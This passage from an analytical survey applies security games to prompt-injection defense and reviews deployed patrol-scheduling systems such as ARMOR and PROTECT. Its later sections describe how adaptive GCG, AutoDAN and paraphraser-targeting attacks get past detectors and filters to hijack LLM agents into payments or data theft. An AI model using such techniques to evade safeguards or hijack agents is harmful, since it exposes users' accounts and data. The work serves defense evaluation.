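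*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) addresses two ways of defeating the random choice of markers. An attacker can guess from the public list of markers, or may get the model to reveal a marker in one response and use it in a later request. The paper proposes generating new markers for every request from a secret random value, which works like a cryptographic key. This should make guessing hopeless, but it doesn't stop attacks that succeed without a correct guess.

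### Usefulness, costs and when an attacker gives up

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing every request is an optimal strategy when the defender's payoff counts only safety. The paper looks instead for the most helpful defender among those that never fail. Few operators can expect zero failures, so a more practical payoff is the value of the agent's work minus the expected loss from attacks.

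Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker and each attempt costs them C. An attempt is worth making only if V × ASR* is greater than C, so a rational attacker gives up once ASR* falls below C/V. If an inbox is worth $10 and an attempt costs $5, the threshold is 50%. Neither A nor B in the table would deter this attacker, but the 45% mixture would. Further attempts don't help, since each one costs more than its expected return.

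Any mixture that uses A with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2 deters the attacker, because both attacks then succeed less than half the time. Suppose the agent completes 90% of its users' tasks under A and 78% under B. The minimax mixture then completes 83%, while a mixture that uses A just under half the time completes almost 84%. The operator is better off with the second mixture because it completes more tasks and still deters the attacker, even though an attack would succeed more often (an ASR of nearly 50%).

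This could not happen in a zero-sum game. Here, the operator doesn't receive the $5 an attacker spends on an attempt, and an unfinished task hurts the operator without benefiting the attacker. Once attackers have given up, lowering the ASR further has no value in itself and may reduce usefulness.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) presents a non-zero-sum game of this sort for image classifiers. The attacker pays for each attempt, earns money from successes, may pay a penalty for failures and can choose not to attack. The penalty matters for prompt injection because sending a message costs almost nothing. If a failed attempt costs the attacker a $5 account and a success brings in $10, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of one in three.

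On the defender's side, Samsinger and colleagues count the accuracy a defense loses on ordinary images. In one of their examples, training a classifier on attacks lowered this accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the undefended classifier made fewer mistakes overall as long as attacks were less than about 17% of inputs. Their calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. For an email assistant, a stolen password reset is far worse than a poor summary, so a defense would be worth using even if attacks were a much smaller share of the assistant's inputs.

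A cost per attempt also leaves out the work of finding a good attack. It may not be worth spending $1,000 to break into one inbox worth $10. But if the resulting text works on 45% of similar inboxes and sending it is free, the attacker recovers the $1,000 after sending it to about 220 of them. A defense that makes attacks expensive to find deters attackers much less when they can reuse what they find.

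*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) includes this search in the game. The defender first chooses the rate m at which it finds a vulnerability and the rate μ at which it repairs the vulnerability after a successful attack. The attacker sees these rates and decides how much effort to put into finding the vulnerability before the defender does. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker gives up exactly when mμ is at least vr/c, where v is what each day of access is worth to the attacker, r is the rate at which one unit of effort finds the vulnerability, and c is what that unit costs.

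For example, suppose a day of access is worth $100, and a unit of effort costs $25 and finds an average of one vulnerability a day. The threshold is then 4. If both of the defender's rates are one a day, their product is 1, and an attacker who plays their best response has a 50% chance of winning the race. The defender can deter the attacker by doubling both rates or quadrupling either.

Deterrence may cost more than it saves. Suppose each day of compromise costs the defender $800 and the repair rate stays at one a day. Under Majumdar and Chavan's formulas, the defender should pay for full deterrence only if raising the discovery rate by one a day costs $100 or less. At $150, the best choice is to raise the rate from 1 to about 1.8, which lowers the attacker's chance from a half to a third. At $200 or more, the defender should spend nothing extra and accept the risk. In practice, few operators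 could estimate these rates for attacks they haven't yet seen.

### Game models of attacks on language models

Researchers have published several Stackelberg models of attacks on language models, mostly for jailbreaks. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat a jailbreak as a conversation. In each round the defender accepts, rejects or redirects the attacker's request, and the attacker reads the response before writing the next prompt. If there is a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

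The defender could in principle find the best policy by working backward from the last round, but there are too many possible prompts to do this, so Han and Zhu aim for what they call a local equilibrium. The current prompt must fail, and similar prompts must succeed with an average probability of at most some small ε. This is a much weaker condition than resisting an attacker's best response. If one in 100 similar prompts works, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds that prompt still gets the jailbreak.

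Han and Zhu built a defense called the Purple Agent on this idea. It simulates an attacker's search, remembers prompts that caused jailbreaks and blocks new prompts that closely resemble them. They tested it on the model DeepSeek-V3, averaging over five runs. With the stronger of their two search methods, the results were:

| Attack budget | Jailbreaks without defense | Jailbreaks with Purple Agent | Reduction |
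|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 rounds | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 rounds | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defense clearly helps, but it helps less as the attacker's budget grows. The attacks came from the same family of search methods that the agent simulates. An attacker who knew about the similarity rule could rephrase prompts to get around it, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. DataSentinel, an injection detector trained against a simulated adaptive attacker, later failed against attackers it wasn't trained on.

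The defender's payoff in this model doesn't increase when it helps someone, so rejecting everything would again be optimal. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the agent would hardly affect ordinary use, but they didn't test this on ordinary requests.

The attacker has a structural advantage in the game that Wu and colleagues analyze. The attacker hides a harmful goal behind one or more "skills", such as role-play or metaphor. The defender divides a limited budget among combinations of goals and skills, and one unit is enough to detect one combination perfectly. If defending against one combination gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate in equilibrium is 1 − cp/K, where c is the defender's budget, p is the probability of the most common goal and K is the number of skill combinations.

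Suppose there is one goal, ten skills and a budget of 5. If the attacker uses one skill at a time, the defender can detect each with probability 1/2, so the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. If the attacker combines two skills, there are 45 combinations and the success rate rises to 89%. With three skills, there are 120 combinations and the success rate reaches 96%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, the conference version of the work, concludes that attackers can often create far more combinations than defenders can monitor.

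The assumption that protection doesn't carry over affects how much this matters. If training a model to see through role-play also helps it see through role-play combined with metaphor, the defender doesn't have to cover every combination separately. Wu and colleagues consider a more realistic version in which protection partly carries over and elaborate disguises make the model's answers less useful. The attacker then does best with a limited number of skills.

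Their experiments fit the more modest version better. They approximated the best response by trying ten skills on each harmful request and then concentrating on the weakest point they found. Against GPT-3.5 with an added filter, the share of attempts that passed the filter and got a helpful answer rose from 20% with two skills available to 45% with ten. Combining skills in pairs raised it only to 50%. The attack beat four existing methods on three of the four main target models, but on Vicuna an older method scored 22% and theirs 21%. A true best response can't lose to another allowed attack, so their practical version gives only a lower bound on the best response's success.

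Wu and colleagues also propose a defense that misleads the attacker. The defender pretends to be weak against one disguise, for instance by accepting the request and returning a harmless, useless answer. The attacker then focuses on this false weak point, where the defender has concentrated its budget. In their mathematical model, with ten equally likely goals, ten single skills and a budget of 5, this lowers the attacker's success rate from 95% to 50%. The defense also substantially lowered the success of their own attack on every language model they tested.

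The calculation assumes that attackers believe the false signal. A follower who knows the defender's strategy would discount it, so the result doesn't apply to the usual Stackelberg game, in which the follower observes the strategy correctly. Misleading a prompt injection attacker would also be harder than misleading a jailbreaker. Someone who has told an assistant to forward password resets can check whether they arrive and work, so the defender would have to send convincing decoys.

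*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying security games more broadly to the oversight of AI. Milind Tambe, a coauthor, helped develop the systems that schedule airport and Coast Guard patrols. The paper suggests using security games to decide which training data to audit for sabotage, how to divide reviewers among areas such as medicine and coding before a model's release, and which models to trust with which tasks afterward. It includes no experiments.

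Kim and colleagues assume that attackers can observe the audit policy. They defend this assumption as conservative, since a policy that survives partial leaks should also do well when less leaks. This reasoning holds for a minimax strategy in a zero-sum game, but it can fail in other games, as it did by half a point in the air marshal example.

A company testing an agent for prompt injection could use a security game to divide its testers' time among the agent's email, calendar and payment tools. There are only a few such tools, and the company can estimate the damage an attack on each would do. The game would not determine which injections the testers should write for each tool.

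### Where text differs from patrols

In a patrol game, the players know the targets and roughly what each is worth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no fixed list of targets, and that a defender would have to learn the payoffs while they were changing. The problem is also large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

The two-attack table therefore leaves out the hardest part of evaluating a defense, which is finding the best attack. In the table, the attacker can read it off a row, but a real attacker or evaluator has to run each attack to learn its success rate, and most possible attacks are unknown. Randomized defenses have this problem as much as fixed ones. If someone discovers a third attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both A and B, the worst case for the mixture rises from 45% to 90%, although none of the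 original entries has changed.

Majumdar and Chavan work out when a defender could still find every attack and repair the defense against it. They assume that each round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding any attack that still works, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender eventually finds and blocks them all. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each in a round, their bound gives a 95% probability of finishing within 991 rounds.

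The assumed chance of discovery is hard to justify for text. If a billion wordings would work and testers find ten each round, the average chance of finding any particular one in a round is one in 100 million. Testing can keep up only if each repair also stops many attacks that nobody has found. Majumdar and Chavan also give a formula for this case, which shows that testers who draw one of 1,000 attacks at random each round and repair only that one need about 7,500 rounds on average to cover them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair covers a whole family, they need about 29 rounds. Whether repairs generalize this well is an empirical question, and the attacker's advantage in the skills game also depends on it.

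New tools and longer inputs also keep adding possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can then be certain to cover each attack eventually and still have at least one uncovered at every moment, and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

Even checking a single message can be hard. La Malfa and colleagues study attacks that split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. They prove that a checker can need exponentially many queries to decide whether a new message completes such an attack, if it can only submit inputs to a black box and has no other information about the box's structure. Real injections have structure, such as recurring ways of imitating a user's request, so evaluators can usually search far more efficiently than in this worst case, though attackers can exploit the same structure.

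## Security games in the field: airports, ports, trains and wildlife

A Stackelberg game suits an airport better than it suits an email assistant, because an airport has a limited number of places an attacker might hit and experts can put a rough value on each. Police, coast guards and park rangers have used such games to plan patrols since 2007. They still had to decide what to assume about attackers who watch them, and to judge their systems from few or no attacks.

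Most of the systems came from the University of Southern California, and their developers wrote most of the published evaluations, sometimes with officers of the agencies involved. A 2018 survey by Sinha and colleagues and *Physical security to cybersecurity* (Sinha, 2015) report where the systems were deployed.

| System | What the defender randomizes | What an attacker could watch | Reported use |
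|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport | Checkpoints and dog teams, day after day | Since August 2007 |
| IRIS | Air marshals' flights | Very little, as marshals fly in plain clothes | Pilot in October 2009; in use as of 2018 |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard boat patrols | Boats on open water | Boston from April 2011, New York from February 2012, later Los Angeles and other ports |
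| TRUSTS and MOPSS | Fare checks and police patrols on the Los Angeles Metro | Officers on trains and at stations | Field trials |
| PAWS | Wildlife rangers' patrols | Rangers and their tracks | Trials in Uganda and Malaysia; part of operations by 2018 |

### Checkpoints, dogs and air marshals

Before ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport police staffed one checkpoint a day on the roads into the airport and left it in place all day. They moved through the locations in a fixed, repeating order, so anyone who kept notes could predict the next location (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*).

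ARMOR replaced this rotation with a mixed strategy. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain the game behind it in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008). For each time slot, the police choose which roads to check, and each type of attacker chooses a road or stays away. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack by that road could do, the attacker's abilities and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker. That chance falls as traffic gets heavier. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker who is caught may still benefit from publicity.

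ARMOR then computes the best mixed strategy to commit to when the police don't know which type of attacker they face, and draws each schedule from it. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this problem NP-hard, but the airport's version was small enough to solve. With four attacker types and 784 possible assignments of dog teams, the computation took less than 80 seconds.

The model assumes that attackers know the probabilities, but real attackers have to estimate them by watching, which takes time. Pita and colleagues published two weeks of checkpoint data for one shift, with percentages consistent with 21 checkpoints a week. At one of the five locations, the police set up no checkpoints in the first week and three in the second. An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that this road was always open. If each checkpoint had a 7% chance of being placed there, the average over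 both weeks, about one week in five would have no checkpoint at that location.

The police can override ARMOR by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint, for instance because of a tip-off. Pita and colleagues give an example with three locations and two checkpoints, in which the software picks A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. If an officer forbids C, the police always check A and B, so the mixed strategy becomes a pure one. ARMOR warns users about overrides that conflict strongly with its plan but doesn't block them. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* (2009) that officers rarely used the feature, so the strategy carried out at the airport was probably close to the one planned.

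The developers compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform randomization, which gives every option the same probability. Under ARMOR's payoffs, three dog teams on its schedule scored higher than six on a uniform one. On a Friday, for example, the police's payoff was 1.37 with three teams on ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 with six on the uniform schedule. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR couldn't have scored lower, because it maximizes the payoff used for the comparison. The result for three teams against six is more informative, but it still depends on whether the police valued the targets correctly and whether attackers are rational.

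The developers also varied some of these assumptions. Pita and colleagues found that the checkpoint probabilities hardly changed as one of two attacker types went from 10% to 90% of the threat. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. The police's payoff also stayed similar when indifferent attackers chose at random or chose whatever hurt the police most. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that these attackers choose what is best for the police, but in this application that assumption did little to inflate the payoff. Taylor and colleagues warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule substantially.

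Evidence from outside the model is more limited. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, and the police made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. Pita and colleagues declined to credit earlier arrests to the schedule because nobody had run a controlled experiment. A larger security budget also let the police staff several checkpoints at once instead of one, which could have increased arrests even under the old rotation.

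*IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) introduced a system of the same name that applies a similar game to the US Federal Air Marshal Service. The system has to handle thousands of marshals and tens of thousands of flights. Describing such a game can take hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the developers built a scheme that derives most of them from a smaller set of experts' answers. The service adopted IRIS for a pilot program after an extensive internal review.

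The assumption that attackers can observe the defense is less plausible for air marshals than for checkpoints, because every driver can see a checkpoint but a passenger can't easily tell whether a marshal is on board. Marshals must also fly complete tours, and this constraint means the best strategy against an attacker who watches the defense can differ from the best one against an attacker who doesn't.

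### PROTECT and attackers who make mistakes

PROTECT schedules the US Coast Guard's boat patrols around important sites in a port. An and colleagues describe its first deployment, in Boston, where the Coast Guard divided the port into nine patrol areas. Each patrol starts and ends at the base and visits some of the areas. The crew's activity in each area ranges from sailing past to a longer inspection. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attack but leave time for fewer areas.

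If the Coast Guard runs patrol j and the attacker hits target i, the Coast Guard's payoff is

G = A × R + (1 − A) × P,

where A is the probability that the patrol's activity at the target stops the attack, R is the reward for stopping it and P is the (negative) payoff for failing. With A = 0.5, R = 150 and P = −50, the payoff is 50. A firm of risk analysts estimated the values from possible deaths, injuries and economic damage.

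PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum, so the attacker's payoff in this example is −50. An and colleagues chose this simpler model because otherwise the Coast Guard would have had to estimate separately how much terrorists valued each target.

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker always picks the best target. PROTECT instead uses quantal response, in which better targets are more likely to be picked but mistakes happen, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability that the attacker picks target i is

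qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + … + e^(λUₙ)),

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff at target i, given how well the patrols cover it, and n is the number of targets. The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker finds good targets. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a perfect best response.

An attacker choosing between two options worth 0 and 2 picks the better one 73% of the time at λ = 0.5, 95% at λ = 1.5 and 99.97% at λ = 4. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ from one game can't be used in another without checking the payoff scale.

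With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random and one with λ = 4 nearly always picked a single target. The Coast Guard's experts on terrorist behavior thought a broad range was appropriate, so An and colleagues treated values from 0.5 to 4 as plausible. They computed the best patrol strategy for various values of λ and tested each strategy against attackers from the whole range. The strategy designed for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff when every value in the range was equally likely. The choice of 1.5 is therefore a compromise between possible attackers rather than an estimate from terrorists' behavior, and An and colleagues list choosing λ as a problem for future work.

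An and colleagues compared PROTECT's strategy in simulations with one that assumes a fully rational attacker. The second strategy is minimax because the game is zero-sum. PROTECT's strategy gave the Coast Guard a higher payoff for λ throughout the range from 0.5 to 4. Two cruder strategies, uniform patrols and one that assumed a random attacker, did well at λ = 0 but much worse as the attacker improved.

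No strategy can beat minimax against a perfect attacker, so PROTECT's strategy can do no better than minimax once λ is high enough. The Coast Guard accepted a weaker guarantee in exchange for better results against attackers who make mistakes. That is reasonable if terrorists choose targets roughly as people do in the laboratory experiments that support quantal response, but it would be a poor choice against a group that plans very carefully.

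Errors in carrying out patrols strengthen the case for PROTECT's strategy. Crews get called away, so An and colleagues let each target's actual coverage differ from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. PROTECT's strategy then did better than minimax at every λ they tested, from 0 to 6, and its lead grew with the size of the errors. This is because minimax leaves several targets tied as the defender's worst, and an error at any of them creates a new weak point. If five targets are tied and each is equally likely to get more or less coverage than planned, at least one will get less 31 times out of 32. PROTECT's strategy usually has only one worst target. The conference version (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) also examines errors in the attacker's observations and in the payoffs.

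The published patrol records from Boston show a clear change in the schedules after PROTECT was introduced. Before, patrols peaked on one day of the week and nearly stopped on another, and on some days crews visited less valuable areas more often than valuable ones. Afterward, the quiet day disappeared and crews patrolled the valuable areas steadily all week. The two sets of records aren't strictly comparable, because An and colleagues blurred the counts for security reasons and the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime. But an attacker could easily have exploited a weekly quiet day, so removing it was an improvement regardless of the model's merits.

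Random schedules can look faulty to the people who use them. Coast Guard staff noticed that none of 60 patrols started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program had a bug. If all 24 hours are equally likely, each hour has about an 8% chance of not appearing in 60 patrols, so on average about two hours will be missing.

The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, assess the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. The team compared the patrols before and after PROTECT and concluded that the later patrols were a stronger deterrent. An and colleagues report no scores from the team. The team had also improved the guidance to boat crews on conducting patrols, so it was partly judging its own work.

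Crews had documented no illicit activity in the port before PROTECT and reported some afterward, with no additional boats or staff. An and colleagues see this as support for the model, although they credit both PROTECT and the new guidance for the better patrols. The increase could come from better schedules, better searches or more careful record-keeping, and we can't tell which from these figures. They also cover ordinary offenses rather than terrorism.

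### Fare evaders, terrorists and thieves on the Los Angeles Metro

The Los Angeles Metro had stations without ticket barriers, so it relied on officers checking passengers. TRUSTS randomized these checks. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) presents its successor, MOPSS, which added patrols against terrorism and ordinary crime.

MOPSS uses a separate game for each threat because the offenders behave differently. A fare evader compares the expected fine with the $1.50 ticket. A terrorist watches the patrols and plans far ahead. A thief reacts to opportunities and to the officers in sight, and may strike repeatedly. A patrol schedule designed for one of these offenders could work poorly against another.

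Officers on train patrols also often miss their next train because they are writing a citation or helping a passenger. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues simulated the effect of these delays on the Red Line. With no interruptions, a conventional schedule left 11.2% of riders evading fares. With a 5% chance of delay, the rate rose to 74.3% if officers abandoned the schedule after a delay and 43.9% if they continued arbitrarily. The increase is so large because, in the model, every rider on a route stops paying as soon as the expected fine there drops below $1.50.

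They solved this with a plan that gives probabilities for what to do next at every station and time. A delayed team opens a smartphone app and gets new instructions that start from its current location. In the simulation, the same 5% chance of delay barely changed the evasion rate under this plan.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tested the plan on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day. They used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days, for a total of 855 minutes, and schedules that chose each next step uniformly at random on 10 days, for 765 minutes. The researchers didn't tell the officers which kind they had. The averages per 30 minutes of patrol were:

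| | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniform random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Of these, warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Of these, violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |

The game-theoretic schedules produced 63% more captures (warnings, citations or arrests), a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level in a t-test that weighted each patrol segment by its length. The test treats half-hour segments as independent, which Delle Fave and colleagues justify by noting that officers met different riders at different places in each one. But segments from the same day share the officers, the time of day and anything unusual about that day. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the 21 days than to the fifty-odd segments, so the test somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

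The comparison also understates the advantage of the game-theoretic schedules, because officers could leave a schedule if they thought they would catch more evaders elsewhere. They did so on 8 of the 10 days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones, so the game-theoretic schedules beat random ones that experienced officers had improved. The officers' choices also suggest that they could tell a bad schedule from a good one, even if nobody had told them which was which.

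Almost all of the gain came from checking more people. The game-theoretic schedules sent officers to busier trains and stations, where they could check more passengers in half an hour, but about 16% of checks caught a fare evader under both kinds of schedule. A simple rule of always patrolling the busiest stations might therefore have done as well for three weeks. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no time to test it. They expect riders would eventually learn such a rule and avoid the officers.

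The trial couldn't test that expectation, because riders had no time to learn either strategy. Delle Fave and colleagues point out that their game is zero-sum, so the strategy's guaranteed payoff doesn't depend on whether riders are watching. But that guarantee comes from the model, and the captures are equivalent to a static score because the riders had formed their habits before the patrols began.

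The tests of the other two modules provide much less evidence. In the counter-terrorism exercise, 80 security personnel protected ten stations, following a schedule made by human planners in the morning and one from MOPSS in the afternoon. Observers rated the security at each station every half hour by scoring 12 statements from 0 to 5, and MOPSS did better on all but one. The human planners needed a full day to produce their schedule, according to a longer account by Delle Fave and coauthors, so MOPSS clearly saved work. But one morning and one afternoon are a very small sample, and the observers were rating how secure the stations seemed. The crime test showed that officers could follow the schedules, but it lasted only two hours on each of two days and led to five citations and two arrests, with no other schedule for comparison.

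### Poachers and the patrols that look for them

PAWS plans patrols for wildlife rangers, who may have to cover more than 2,500 square kilometers on foot. Rangers tested it in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda in April 2014, and later evaluations took place there and in Malaysia. In 2018, Sinha and colleagues reported that it had become part of operations. As with the other systems, its adoption is better documented than its effect on crime.

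Sinha and colleagues argue that no one can expect poachers to be fully strategic, so models of their behavior matter more in wildlife protection than at an airport. In one such model, the probability of an attack on an area is proportional to e^(w·c + a), where c is the area's patrol coverage, a is its attractiveness and w is a negative number that measures how much patrols deter poachers. If w is −4 and two equally attractive areas have coverages of 50% and 25%, the less protected area gets 73% of the attacks.

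Poaching is frequent enough that researchers can estimate w and a from data, which nobody could do for terrorism in Boston harbor. But rangers find snares mainly where they patrol, so an area with few recorded snares may be safe or just rarely patrolled. More patrols in an area can also raise the number of snares found there while reducing the number set.

### Evaluating a defense when attacks are too rare to count

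Suppose terrorists attack a certain airport once every ten years on average. The chance of five years without an attack is 61% if the police install a system that does nothing, and 78% if the system halves the rate of attacks. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the system works.

Taylor and colleagues developed their framework for this situation. An agency wants to reduce the combined cost of the defense, the number of attacks and the damage each one does. Since it can seldom measure the last two, it must rely on indirect evidence. Taylor and colleagues classify tests by type, from mathematical analysis through simulation and laboratory studies to trials with real guards, and rate each for accuracy and cost. They recommend combining several types because each has different weaknesses.

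Mathematical analysis can show that a schedule is good if the model is right. It needs few resources, gives exact results, and lets the evaluator change one assumption at a time. Taylor and colleagues rate its accuracy high and that of mock attacks low, which makes sense only if accuracy mostly means precision and repeatability. If the model of the attacker is wrong, exact results don't help much in predicting what real attackers would do.

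One series of laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about people by paying volunteers to play a game in which they tried to take gold that pirates were defending. ARMOR's strategy did better than uniform randomization in every condition, whether the players could see the defender's probabilities perfectly, partly or not at all. Strategies designed to exploit human errors did even better against some players. Volunteers playing for small sums may choose differently from terrorists.

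Mock attacks by security professionals can reveal weaknesses missing from the model, such as a guard who waves colleagues through. They are expensive and hard to repeat, and a single attack may not be representative. They can also be dangerous if armed guards don't know that the attack is a drill, but warning the guards makes the test less realistic.

The number of captures doesn't show how many people got past a defense, and it can fall when the defense improves. Suppose 100 people a year try to bring a weapon past checkpoints that catch 10% of them, so 10 are caught and 90 get through. A better schedule doubles the catch rate to 20%, and word of it reduces the attempts to 40. The police then catch only 8 people, although the number who get through has dropped to 32. To make captures more informative, Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at the checkpoints with arrests by other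 means at the same airport over the same period. If only checkpoint arrests rise, a general increase in crime is a less likely explanation.

Deterrence may be the main benefit of a defense, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. A model can include not attacking as one of the attacker's options, as ARMOR's does, but the result then depends on how risk-averse the attacker is assumed to be. Taylor and colleagues count an attacker who goes elsewhere as deterred because the airport's police are responsible only for the airport, though a national government might not.

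An agency could in principle learn more by switching the system on and off at random and comparing the results. Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical, and possibly unethical, when lives are at stake. The Metro trial was possible because the worst outcome was some unpaid fares.

Developers and agencies often cite deployment as evidence that these systems work. Sinha and colleagues call them one of the most successful applications of game theory, and the Coast Guard declared PROTECT a success before extending it to other ports. An agency that keeps using a system has presumably found it affordable and workable, and its experts would probably have noticed an obvious flaw. But the airport police had also deployed the old checkpoint rotation, which anyone could beat by writing down the pattern. Deployment can't prove that a defense works against determined attackers if few of them test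 it.

The evidence indicates that the new schedules were less predictable than the ones they replaced and matched coverage more closely to the value of the targets. Metro patrols that used them also caught more fare evaders per hour. It is unknown whether the schedules prevented any terrorist attacks.

### Applying the lessons to attack success rates

People who evaluate prompt injection defenses have the advantage of being able to run thousands of attacks against a copy of the system without endangering anyone. They still have to decide what kind of attacker the score describes, and can use quantal response to check how much this decision matters.

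Take again the two invented defenses and two attacks, with success rates of 10% and 80% against A and 70% and 20% against B. Suppose the attacker gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure and chooses between the attacks by quantal response. The expected attack success rates are:

| | λ = 0 (random choice) | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 45% | 66% | 78% | 80% |
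| Defense B | 45% | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| Random mixture, A with probability 5/12 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

B is at least as good as A at every level of skill, so a developer choosing between them doesn't need to know λ. But the size of the risk depends heavily on λ. The mixture does equally well against all of these attackers as long as they get only one attempt and can't tell which defense they face. If two defenses in the table ranked differently at different levels of skill, the developer would have to learn more about the likely attackers before choosing.

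Quantal response probably understates the strength of prompt injection attackers. It describes people who know their options and sometimes pick a worse one. Prompt injection attackers more often fail because they haven't yet found a text that works, and once someone finds one, others can copy it without skill. PROTECT's designers could justify a moderate λ because a terrorist has to choose a target after few rehearsals. An attacker who can test injections on an email assistant in their own account may come much closer to a best response.

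The difference between a planned strategy and the one carried out matters for software as well. Suppose an injection detector reduces the ASR from 80% to 10% but times out on 5% of messages, which the assistant then reads unchecked. If the timeouts are random, the overall ASR is 13.5%. If an attacker discovers that very long messages cause them, the ASR returns to 80%. An evaluator who tests the detector on its own would still report 10%, so the test has to cover the whole assistant as it runs in practice, including what it does when a check fails.

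## Experiments that attacked published defenses again

Researchers working on image classifiers faced adaptive attackers years before anyone had named prompt injection. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing its pixels slightly, and usually finds the change with gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Some defenses made these gradients useless to attackers but left the classifier's errors in place. Standard attacks then failed, so the classifier looked robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways to get around such defenses. The new attacks defeated seven of nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year.

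By 2020, testing against adaptive attacks had become standard practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them this way. Some of the techniques worked on several defenses, but none would have worked on all thirteen. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to tune each one to its defense. A defense can therefore pass an adaptive test because the tester adapted the attack badly.

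### Eight agent defenses and an attack for each

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to prompt injection. They took 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result, such as a product review, that contains an injection. In half of the cases, the attacker wants the agent to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, and in the rest, to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. They tested two agents, which ran on the small open models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker white-box access to both the agent and the defense.

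Most of the attacks use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method first developed for jailbreaks. GCG adds a string of tokens to the injection and repeatedly improves it. At each step it uses gradients to find promising token swaps, tries them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a chosen response, which here was the start of a call to the attacker's tool. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

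Zhan and colleagues then adapted the method to each defense. For detectors, they also optimized the string to make the detector classify the text as harmless. The detection rate of one classifier fell from 61% to 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings. They attacked this filter with AutoDAN, a variant that produces more natural text. Another defense paraphrases incoming text, which scrambles optimized strings. They attacked it by combining a string that hijacked the agent with another that made the paraphraser reproduce the hijacking string.

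All eight defenses ended up with an ASR above 50%. Without any defense, plain injections had succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The adaptive figures are higher than the Llama baseline partly because the attacker was now optimizing at all, so they don't show that the defenses made the agent less safe. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of adapting to the defense from the effect of optimizing:

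| Defense | Agent | ASR, string optimized without the defense | ASR, string adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

An evaluator can run a well-known optimizer against a defense without adapting the attack to that defense. For example, an evaluator who tried ordinary GCG against paraphrasing on the Llama agent would have reported an attack success rate of 8%.

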